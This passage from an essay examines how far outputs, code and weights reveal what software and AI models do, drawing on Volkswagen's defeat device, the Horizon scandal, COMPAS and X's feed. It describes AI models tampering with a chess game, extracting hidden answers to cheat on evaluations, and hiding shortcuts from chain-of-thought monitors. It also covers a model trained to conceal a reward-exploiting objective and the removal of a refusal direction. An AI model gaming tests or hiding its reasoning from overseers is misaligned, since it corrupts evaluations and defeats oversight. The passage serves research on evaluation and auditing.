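A model can also pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told AI models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game's software in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. It never won a normal game, but anyone who saw only the results might have taken it for one of the strongest chess players in the world. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted something similar in 36% of its 123 runs.

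The researchers weren't fooled because they could look at the moves and files. But a tester who catches cheating still has to decide how to score it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem when trying to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

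| How METR could count the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

Each choice is defensible for some purpose, but counting a cheating attempt as a failure makes the model look too weak if it might have done the task honestly. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which were among the most informative. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of others.

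METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It added that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection. A clean record could then mean either that the model behaves well or that it hides its faults, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't help to tell which.

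### A system's explanation of itself

If a system is asked why it did something, its explanation is also an output. The payment program's last line could print "I checked this account carefully" whether or not it had. Deep Blue's log was more useful because the program recorded its calculations as it worked.

Modern language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the answer, because the model uses what it has already written to produce the next words. But the model produces its reasoning in the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing forces it to be an accurate record. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how well the text reflects what led to the answer.

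Researchers usually test a model's explanation by introducing a known influence on its answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues pushed models towards wrong answers, for example by giving them sample questions whose right answer was always (A). Such nudges lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36%, but the models' explanations almost never mentioned the nudges and gave other arguments for the answers instead.

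Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested later models, which were trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are old now, so the exact figures matter less than the method. Testers must be able to read the model's reasoning, but they don't need access to its internals.

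A model's reasoning can be very informative even when it is unreliable. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, describes using one language model to read another's reasoning and look for reward hacking, or getting a high score by a shortcut that the trainers didn't intend. This worked far better than looking only at the model's actions and final answers. For example, a model may write in its reasoning that it plans to make the tests pass without fixing the program, while the finished code looks normal. The monitor could be a weaker model than the one it monitored.

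The OpenAI researchers used such a monitor in training to penalise the model whenever its reasoning mentioned a shortcut. This helped at first, but with too much of this training the model kept taking shortcuts and stopped writing about them.

Something similar happened at Google by accident, when a penalty meant for shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning in one training run. The share of shortcuts the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026; main figures quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this run as an example of why the company doesn't penalise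 what a model writes in its reasoning.

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the training was working. This was a small run and not part of any released model. But Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty didn't reach the reasoning, and that model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. So the penalty probably caused the first model to stop mentioning them.

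A model may also write less of its reasoning down for other reasons. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote its reasoning down less often than earlier models did. OpenAI said it hadn't intended this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected models' thoughts to keep getting harder to monitor.

### What outputs can settle

A single output can refute a claim that something never happens. One counterexample would disprove Goldbach's conjecture, even if nobody understood why it failed. Similarly, one fare that is too high would refute a manufacturer's claim that its taxi meter never overcharges. The passenger could show this without the meter's code or the manufacturer's help.

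Outputs can also refute claims about rates. Suppose a company says that its system fails on no more than one request in a million, and a tester finds a failure among the first ten requests picked at random. If the company were right, the chance of this would be at most about one in 100,000. A few tests can therefore make such a claim hard to believe, although supporting it would take millions.

Another advantage of tests over reading code is that they cover the whole system as it runs. The proof for the seL4 kernel assumed that the hardware worked, but a test on a real machine will sometimes fail because of a hardware fault. The bug behind Deep Blue's strange rook move in the first game wasn't in anyone's description of how the machine chose its moves, but its effect was visible on the board. A commercial AI product usually combines a model with hidden instructions, filters and other software,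 any of which can change what the user sees, so someone who studied only the model could miss a fault in the filter.

This also means that a test result applies only to the set-up that produced it. METR thinks that the prompts in its testing software and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A company may change the hidden instructions or replace the model without changing the product's name. If the system is nondeterministic, it may not repeat a bad output even when nothing has changed, and the owner can then deny that it happened. A tester who finds a bad output should therefore save the exact input, the time and any version number the system gives, and ideally have an independent person watch the next attempt.

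## What was learned when closed software was opened?

Outsiders have sometimes obtained code or records that a software owner withheld, or found ways to study the software without them. In four disputes, over diesel cars, post office accounts, criminal sentencing and a social network's feed, what they learned depended heavily on what they obtained.

### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

A team at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars around California with portable measuring equipment. Two of them emitted far more nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that harm the lungs, than the US limit of 0.043 grams per kilometre, although both met the standard in the laboratory. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) doesn't name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen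 vehicles* (2015) identifies the two cars as Volkswagens.

| Test | Car A (g/km) | Car B (g/km) |
|---|---|---|
| Official US city test, in the laboratory | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| Highway | 0.614 | 0.344 |
| Los Angeles streets | 0.989 | 0.809 |
| Hills | 1.505 | 0.671 |
| San Diego streets | 1.480 | 0.675 |
| San Francisco streets | – | 0.815 |

In the hills, car A emitted 35 times the NOx limit and 68 times as much as in the laboratory. Only the laboratory test included a cold start, which normally raises NOx emissions, so one would have expected lower emissions on the road.

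The measurements didn't reveal the cause of the high emissions. The third car stayed near the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times as much in the hills, so a high reading on the road was not proof of cheating. On a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, Car B averaged six times the limit, yet it complied on some flat stretches of highway under cruise control. Thompson and colleagues suggested that its catalyst might be too small, or that it might be injecting too little of the fluid that breaks down NOx, so that drivers could refill it less often. They took the good laboratory results as further confirmation that neither Volkswagen had a fault, and both cars were in fact working as the company intended.

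California's air regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then asked Volkswagen for an explanation. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company's employees spent over 18 months giving the regulators test results, data and presentations that pointed to innocent mechanical problems.

Regulators did have records about the cars. Before selling a model, a carmaker had to describe and justify every feature that adjusted the emission controls in response to speed, temperature or anything else, according to a plea agreement between the U.S. Department of Justice and IAV, an engineering firm half-owned by Volkswagen. But carmakers wrote these descriptions themselves, and Volkswagen concealed the feature it used to cheat on emissions tests.

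The regulators made clear that they would not approve the next year's diesel models without a proper explanation. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained a "defeat device", which reduced the emission controls in normal driving. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* put the number of US cars at roughly 482,000 and their emissions at up to 40 times the standard. The regulators therefore established the cheating through road tests, persistence and a confession, before any outsider had published a full account of the code.

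### How the software recognised a test

Contag, Li and colleagues gave that account in 2017, in *How They Did It*. They didn't have the source code, so they worked from compiled engine software, which they got from a Volkswagen website for repair shops and from car enthusiasts who modify their engines. They also used technical documents that the enthusiasts had been trading. The documents carried the copyright of Bosch, which made the engine computer, but the researchers couldn't be sure the documents were genuine, so they checked important parts against the software.

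In an official test, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. The main US schedule lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km. The software used this predictability as follows:

1. When the engine started, the software treated the trip as a possible test if temperatures and air pressure were within certain broad limits.
2. It kept track of the time and the distance covered. For each of several official tests, it stored the smallest and largest distance that a car following the schedule could plausibly have covered by each moment.
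3. If the car went outside those limits, the software ruled out that test for the rest of the trip.
4. Once it had ruled out every test, it switched to the settings for ordinary driving.

A driver who covers 12 km in the first ten minutes, for example, is far ahead of the US city schedule. Some later versions also checked the steering wheel, because a car on rollers doesn't need steering. For the three test profiles with the loosest distance limits, the software ruled out a test if the wheel was turned more than 20 degrees for over a second.

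Bosch's documents called the result the "acoustic condition". It determined which of two sets of values the engine computer used, for example to set how much exhaust gas to send back through the engine. Recirculating more exhaust reduces NOx but produces more soot, which wears out the soot filter. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint by New York's attorney general that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the company had to make it last 120,000.

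This explains the pattern in the 2014 measurements much better than a small catalyst does. Repeating the official test could never have exposed the cheating, because every repetition would have met the conditions for clean running.

Contag and colleagues then wrote a program to look for the same mechanism in other versions of the software. It successfully analysed 924 versions, taking less than two minutes each on average, and found a potential defeat device in 406. In 73 of those, every test profile was switched off, so the code's presence didn't prove that the car used it. The researchers confirmed that the mechanism affected the exhaust recirculation settings in 247 versions.

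The program worked because it searched specifically for pairs of stored curves that set upper and lower limits on distance. It would have missed the simpler device that the team found by hand in the software for a Fiat 500X. That car cleaned its NOx trap less often starting 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, while the European test takes about 20 minutes. Fiat Chrysler had stated that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test, which could be literally true because the device was a timer.

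Reading the code also did not establish who was responsible. Bosch wrote the software and carmakers chose the numerical settings for each model, but Contag and colleagues found no evidence that carmakers wrote any of the code. The U.S. Department of Justice could explain more about people's intentions because it had Volkswagen's admissions and the results of a criminal investigation. By its account, Volkswagen's engineers resorted to the software when they realised they couldn't design a diesel that would both meet the new limits and sell. In 2014 they added the steering-wheel check through an update, which the company said would improve durability and emissions. Contag and colleagues found the check in software dated December 2014, when California was already investigating.

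Testers can still look for defeat devices without the code if they vary the test conditions. *Catching defeat devices*, by the ICCT, which commissioned the West Virginia study, sets out a seven-step method for finding suspicious changes in emission controls by testing the vehicle, and tries it on two Mercedes cars.

### Horizon and the missing money

In 2000 the British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built and run by a company that became part of Fujitsu. Independent contractors called subpostmasters managed most branches. Every four or five weeks they compared their branch's cash and stock with the amounts Horizon calculated should be there.

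Suppose a branch started with £20,000 in cash and Horizon recorded £50,000 coming in and £45,000 going out. The branch should have had £25,000. If the subpostmaster counted only £22,000, £3,000 might have gone missing, or Horizon might have recorded a transaction wrongly. The subpostmaster could count the cash again but had little means of checking whether Horizon was wrong.

The Post Office held subpostmasters responsible for such shortfalls and prosecuted many of them. More than 900 people were reportedly convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). When 555 subpostmasters sued, the Post Office maintained that the system was "robust" and extremely unlikely to be the cause. It blamed carelessness, mistakes or crime in the branches (Fraser, 2019, *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*).

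The lawsuit gave the subpostmasters' computer expert access to Fujitsu's fault reports and its list of known errors, which the Post Office had at first resisted handing over. These records were good evidence because support staff had written them for their own use while trying to fix the system, often years before the trial.

The first bug in Fraser's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), the receipts and payments mismatch, affected about 60 branches in 2010. Notes from a meeting about how to correct the branches' accounts record a warning that changing the figures from outside could raise questions about tampering.

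Another fault came to light in Dalmellington, Scotland, in 2015. When a subpostmaster recorded the transfer of £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch, the screen didn't clear, and each further press of the key recorded the transfer again. After four recordings, Horizon's total included £24,000 that had never existed. Fujitsu searched its data and found 112 duplicated transfers at 88 branches over five years.

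The Post Office had also assured people that nobody could alter a branch's transactions remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. The judge accepted testimony from Richard Roll, who had worked in Fujitsu's support team in the early 2000s, that staff could and did make such changes. In the original system, Fujitsu could insert a transaction that appeared to come from the branch. The logs couldn't show whether or how often staff had misused this access, because for several years they recorded when users with special privileges logged on and off, but not what those users did in between.

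The judge found that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust", and that the version used from 2010 to 2017 was better but still had a significant number of bugs. These findings refuted the general assurance that Horizon was robust, but they didn't establish the cause of each shortfall, which would have required the branch's records for that month. Fujitsu kept a fuller audit record of transactions, but subpostmasters couldn't consult it themselves. The Post Office had to request extracts, and the parties disputed at trial whether Fujitsu's charges had discouraged it from asking.

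In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, finding that the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon had made fair trials impossible. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute, without deciding in each case whether a bug had caused the shortfall.

### The presumption that computers work

The law had made it harder for subpostmasters to challenge Horizon. Until 2000, anyone using a computer-produced document in a criminal trial in England and Wales had to prove that the computer was working properly. A 1999 act repealed this rule. The UK government explains that courts have since presumed that a computer was working properly at the relevant time unless there is explicit evidence to the contrary. Mayer Brown notes that Parliament had repealed a similar rule for civil cases in 1995 and that no presumption replaced it.

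According to EWI's *Call for evidence use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, a defendant can rebut the presumption that software was working correctly by showing that it may not have been. The side relying on the software then has to prove that it was. But the evidence a subpostmaster needed was mostly in Fujitsu's fault records. Without them, a subpostmaster with an unexplained shortfall had only their own word against the computer's figures. Probable Futures, a university research project, argues from the Horizon cases that prosecutors and software developers should have to prove that software is reliable, rather than defendants having to raise doubts about it first.

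There is a reasonable case for some presumption that computers work correctly, because criminal trials are full of text messages, phone records and till receipts, and proving that every device had worked would take a lot of time for little benefit. It is also unclear how much of the injustice came from this rule. Prosecutors already had to disclose material that might help the defence, and the presumption would have done less damage if the Post Office had done so. But prosecutors may be less likely to overlook a system's fault records if they have to prove that it is reliable.

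In January 2025, the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sought views on changing the rule. EWI reports that the Ministry of Justice wanted any reform to cover evidence generated by software, including AI, and to exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records. This distinction could be awkward to apply to Horizon, because the duplicated £8,000 was an error in recording a transfer, while the shortfall was calculated.

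The consultation closed on 15 April 2025, and Keir Starmer's government, which ran it, ended in 2026. The consultation didn't itself change the law. Replacing the presumption would take an act of Parliament or a new court decision.

### COMPAS and one defendant's score

COMPAS is a program that helps US courts and prisons estimate how likely someone is to commit another crime. Staff enter facts from the person's record and answers to a questionnaire, and the program returns risk scores from 1 to 10. Its maker, Northpointe (now called Equivant), published the general form of some of its formulas but kept the weights secret. A defendant might know that being young raised the score, but not by how much.

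Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of a score whose calculation was a trade secret.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis. It reasoned that he could check the questionnaire answers and public records behind the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it held that a score mustn't determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that judges must receive warnings with it, including that the method is secret and that the scores rest on data about groups. The court was right that defendants can find some errors by checking the inputs, but they still can't check how the score is calculated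 from them.

Two months before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an analysis by Julia Angwin and colleagues. They used a public records request to obtain the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and court records to find out who was charged with a new crime within two years. They didn't need the formula for this. The table counts scores of 5 or more as "higher risk".

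| Result in Broward County | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Low risk, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica emphasised the first two rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe denied that the tool was biased and pointed to the last row, where a higher-risk score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

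Both calculations were correct. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed how they are connected. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of those rated higher risk who reoffend, and m the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk. The share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score is then

p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

In these data, p was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the first factor was about 1.06 and 0.65 respectively. Even if v and m had been the same for both groups, black defendants who didn't reoffend would have been about 1.6 times as likely to get a higher-risk score. An imperfect tool can't equalise all these rates when p differs, and publishing the formula wouldn't have settled which of them a fair tool should equalise. The reoffending figures also depend on whom the police arrest, so p doesn't measure behaviour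 alone.

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time on the Florida data, compared with about 65% for COMPAS. They contrasted their two inputs with the 137 that COMPAS might use. Equivant objected that most of those questions served other purposes and that the risk score used only six inputs. If so, the secret formula was much simpler than people had assumed, which makes its similar accuracy less surprising but doesn't make the secrecy easier to justify.

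This result is useful to a court deciding whether to buy COMPAS, because the court can get about the same accuracy from a formula that everyone can read. It doesn't show whether Loomis's own score was right. Two tools that are each right 65% of the time can make the same prediction for every person, or different predictions for as many as 70% of people if they are never wrong about the same person.

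In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker tried to reconstruct more of the formula. They found signs that age affected the score in a more complicated way than ProPublica's analysis had assumed, and they found people with long criminal records and surprisingly low scores. Data entry errors might explain those scores, but the researchers couldn't be sure because they lacked some of the inputs. Northpointe's staff disputed their conclusions.

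*When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), by the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with an almost perfect record of rehabilitation who was refused parole after a high COMPAS score. He compared his questionnaire with those of other prisoners and found an answer he believed was wrong. He couldn't show how much it had raised his score, because he didn't know its weight. Anyone with the formula could have changed that answer and recalculated the score.

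### X publishes its code

Twitter (now X) published much of the code for its recommendation system on 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. Users had long suspected the system of favouring or hiding certain people. The code showed the main steps in filling a user's "For You" feed. The system collected about 1,500 candidate posts, used a neural network to estimate how likely the user was to like, reply to or otherwise react to each one, combined these probabilities into a score, and applied filters and rules, such as a limit on consecutive posts by the same author.

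The company also published the numbers it used in early April to combine the probabilities. A like counted 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report of abuse −369. Suppose the network gives one post a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. Considering only these reactions, its score is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.235. Another post, with a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, scores 0.43 and ranks higher. But if the network also gives the second post a 0.1% chance of a report, its score falls to about 0.06, below the first post's.

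An outsider could therefore understand the scoring rule and still not know which post would score highest. The probabilities came from a network with about 48 million weights, which Twitter did not release. It also withheld the training data and code that it thought could compromise users' safety or privacy. Even with the trained network, an outsider would have needed the user's history and the posts available at that moment. Twitter could also change the scoring numbers at any time, and said it had adjusted them periodically.

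The code revealed labels for whether a post's author was Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. Twitter said it used these only to measure how changes to the system affected different groups, and it soon removed them. Nothing in the published code showed the labels raising anyone's score, but a boost could have been applied elsewhere. In February the newsletter Platformer had reported that engineers had artificially increased the reach of Musk's posts, and the release neither confirmed nor refuted that.

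Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan concluded in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023) that the scoring formula was the most informative part of the release, and that outsiders could learn little from the code without the trained models and the data.

X published the code of a redesigned system on 20 January 2026. According to its documentation, the company had removed every hand-designed feature and most of the hand-written rules. A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, now predicted reactions from the user's past activity. The code listed the reactions, including likes, replies, blocks and reports, and showed that the system multiplied each one's probability by a number and added the results. This time X left out those numbers, citing security. It also left out the production model's trained weights and the data used to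 train it.

The newer code was less informative than the old in one respect. In 2023, readers could work out that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. In the redesigned system, more decisions depended on learned weights, and readers couldn't see the multipliers either. Researchers couldn't use either release to predict which posts a particular user would see.

Researchers learned more about the feed's effects by recording what it showed people. Smitha Milli and colleagues did this in February 2023, before the first release, for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). About 800 users installed a browser extension that collected posts from their personalised feed and the posts they would have seen in a chronological feed. Of the political posts, 62% in the personalised feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological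 one. This method measures a tendency across many users without needing the feed's code, but it can't show which part of the system caused the difference.

The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data on the platform. That data may be more useful than another code release for studying how the feed affects people.

### Which missing piece would have helped

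COMPAS would have been the easiest of these systems to open completely. If Equivant is right that the risk score uses six inputs, a defendant could reproduce it by hand with a table of weights and a few instructions. The formula was secret, but there is little reason to think it was hard to understand. X's feed would still be hard to predict even if the company published everything, because reproducing one user's feed would require the trained network, that user's private history and a snapshot of millions of posts.

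Publishing Horizon's source code in 2005 would have helped experts find faults, but a subpostmaster accused of taking £3,000 needed to know what had happened at one branch on particular days. Only the transaction records and fault reports could show that, and the organisation under suspicion controlled them, as with Deep Blue's logs. By contrast, the same Volkswagen program ran in thousands of cars and responded to conditions that anyone could reproduce. Once researchers knew its rule, they could predict when a car would keep its emissions low.

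They also had good reason to think they were reading the right program, since much of it came from the website that repair shops used to update customers' cars. People who read X's code could see what the company had published, but they couldn't confirm that its servers were running that version, with those settings, when a particular user opened the app. An independent inspector could check this without the company having to publish the rest.

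## Do a neural network's weights reveal what it will do?

When X published the code of its redesigned feed in 2026, it left out the trained weights, and for a neural network that means leaving out most of the behaviour. The code that runs a network is usually short and generic. Here is a complete one with two inputs, each of them a switch that is off (0) or on (1):

```
read x, y
h1 = max(0, x + y + b1)
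h2 = max(0, x + y + b2)
print v1 × h1 + v2 × h2
```

The last three lines each describe a unit, and max(0, …) turns any negative result into 0. Nobody can tell from this code what the network detects, because that depends on four weights, b1, b2, v1 and v2, which the computer loads from a separate file. (The connections from x and y have weights too, but here they are all 1.)

Suppose b1 is 0, b2 is −1, v1 is 1 and v2 is −2. If both switches are on, h1 is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 and h2 is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the output is 1 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. If only one is on, h1 is 1 and h2 is 0, so the output is 1. Changing v1 and v2 gives a different detector without touching the code:

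| v1 | v2 | Both off | One on | Both on | What the network detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Exactly one switch on |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | At least one switch on |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Both switches on |

A real network gets these numbers from training rather than from a person. Training usually starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones.

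The code that runs a neural network stays short even when the network is large. In 2023 the programmer Andrej Karpathy wrote a program of about 700 lines that runs Meta's Llama 2 language models. It can run a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights or a toy model with 15 million that writes children's stories. Someone who reads the program learns how the computer combines the weights, but almost nothing about what either model will write.

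### Is running the network the only way?

A language model does the same kind of arithmetic, with extra steps that combine information from different parts of the text. It gives a score to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Llama 3.3 70B has about 70 billion weights and uses each of them in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Someone doing one operation a second would need about 4,400 years to find the next token. A suitable computer can find it in a fraction of a second, but only by running the model.

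Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that the only way to predict a large network's output is to run it. He compares the network to a calculator that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. If it gets 120 multiplications right, we know only that those 120 entries are correct. We trust an ordinary pocket calculator because engineers understand its method and tests support that understanding. For a neural network, Worden says, the only theory is the list of weights, and using the list to predict an output means running the network on that exact input. He also argues that we can't draw general conclusions from the weights, because a tiny change in the input might change the output completely. He thinks this will remain true however clever future engineers or AI systems become.

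This is a fair description of large language models today. Nobody has a summary of such a model that is much shorter than its weights and still predicts its text. But Worden's argument that this must always be so seems too strong, because a long list of numbers can have a pattern.

The network in the first row of the table is a simple example. For any numbers x and y, let s be their sum. If s is below 0, the output is 0. If s is between 0 and 1, the output is s. If s is above 1, the output is s − 2(s − 1), which simplifies to 2 − s and is less than 1. So we know without running the network that its output is never above 1.

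In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues did something similar with larger networks. They proved properties of experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 max(0, …) units. The proofs covered whole ranges of inputs, such as every case where the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Each unit's output can be either 0 or positive, which gives up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, but their program could rule out most of these without checking them individually.

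A 2023 experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues comes closer to Worden's calculator. They studied a small network trained to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. Its weights looked like an unstructured list, but they worked out that the network was turning numbers into angles and combining them with rules from trigonometry. After training on 30% of the possible sums, it could do practically all of them. No one has managed anything like this for a whole language model, and the proof methods become far too slow at that size.

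### Identical weights, different text

Running the right weights on the right prompt may not reproduce the text that the company's server produced. Most products pick tokens partly at random, favoring those with higher scores. Developers can switch this off by setting the "temperature" to 0, which makes the program always take the token with the highest score. The text should then be the same every time.

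Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, tested this with Qwen3-235B, a model whose weights are public. The company sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

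The underlying cause is rounding, which can make a total depend slightly on the order of the additions. When two tokens have almost the same score, this can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

Thinking Machines Lab found that the order of addition varies because a server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up long sums differently depending on the size of the batch. People had often assumed that it varied because the parts of a chip finish their work at unpredictable times. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would give the same answers. But users can't see how busy the server is, so the output looks nondeterministic to them.

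The remedy is to do the additions in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the system was slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, and an earlier version of the fix took 55 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, built on this work. Yuan et al.'s *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) proposes keeping more digits during the calculations to reduce rounding errors.

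Different hardware or a new software version can still change the result, so an outsider would need the weights, the prompt and a good deal of information about the server to reproduce a disputed answer exactly.

### Looking for features

Interpretability researchers try to find out what goes on inside a network. Most of them look for internal signs that a model is about to behave in a certain way, such as refusing a request, rather than trying to predict each word.

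They mostly study activations, the numbers that a network computes on the way from input to output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to neural activity in the brain. In the switch network, the activations are h1 and h2. With switches as inputs, h2 is above 0 only when both are on, so it detects that case. Someone who notices this can explain why the version with v2 = −2 outputs 0 when both switches are on.

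In a large model, a single unit often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the activations into a larger set of "features", only a few of which are active at once. They label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. A feature might respond to legal language or to bugs in computer code.

A label is only a guess about what a feature does, so researchers also test what happens when they change the activations. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models with public weights. In each, they found a single pattern of activations that largely controlled refusals. Removing it made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This lets researchers predict a class of outputs, which Worden's argument would seem to rule out, although the prediction holds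 only for most requests.

### An audit for a hidden objective

Arditi and colleagues knew they were looking for refusals, but an auditor may not know what to look for. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this harder case in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by giving a model a secret objective and asking other researchers to find out what was wrong with it.

The objective involved reward models, which are programs that grade a language model's answers during training. The hidden aim was to give whatever answers reward models would score highly, including by exploiting their flaws. The training had three parts:

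1. The researchers trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models. According to these documents, for example, reward models preferred recipes that contained chocolate, even where it didn't belong.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of the biases. It then exploited the other five as well, although it had only read about them. This suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just 47 separate habits.
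3. They trained it not to reveal the objective when questioned.

Four teams who knew nothing about the model's objective had up to three days to investigate. Three teams had the weights, tools for examining the activations, and the training data. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers. The first three teams all found the objective in that time, and the fourth didn't.

The successful teams questioned the model, looked for suspicious features with sparse autoencoders and searched the training data. The data was especially useful because it contained the invented documents, which largely described what the model had learned. If a model learned a bad objective by accident, its training data probably wouldn't contain such documents, but it might still show which behaviour the developers had rewarded by mistake.

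It is therefore hard to say how much the weights contributed. The fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights, and it was only one team, which may have been less skilled or less lucky. Its failure also doesn't prove that the outputs contained no clues. In a follow-up study, Marks and colleagues tried making the model write the user's side of a conversation. This can reveal things a model has learned to hide when it answers as the assistant, and it doesn't require looking at the weights.

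AI agents can repeat the game many times without remembering the solution. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reported that a single agent with chat, interpretability tools and the training data won 13% of the time. Agents tended to get stuck on their first idea. When another agent pooled the findings of many investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to winning. In one run, the agent saw signs in the activations that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. The 42% may somewhat overstate the agents' ability, because the developers also used this game while building them.

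Newer evidence suggests that the training data isn't always necessary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. One network writes the description, and another tries to reconstruct the original activations from it. Agents using this tool found the same model's hidden objective without seeing its training data.

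But a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. Developers start training such a tool with another model's guesses about what the activations mean. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a tool whose training started with entirely implausible guesses ended up reconstructing the activations nearly as well as usual, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Auditors should therefore treat these tools' descriptions as leads to follow up.

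### White-box against black-box tools

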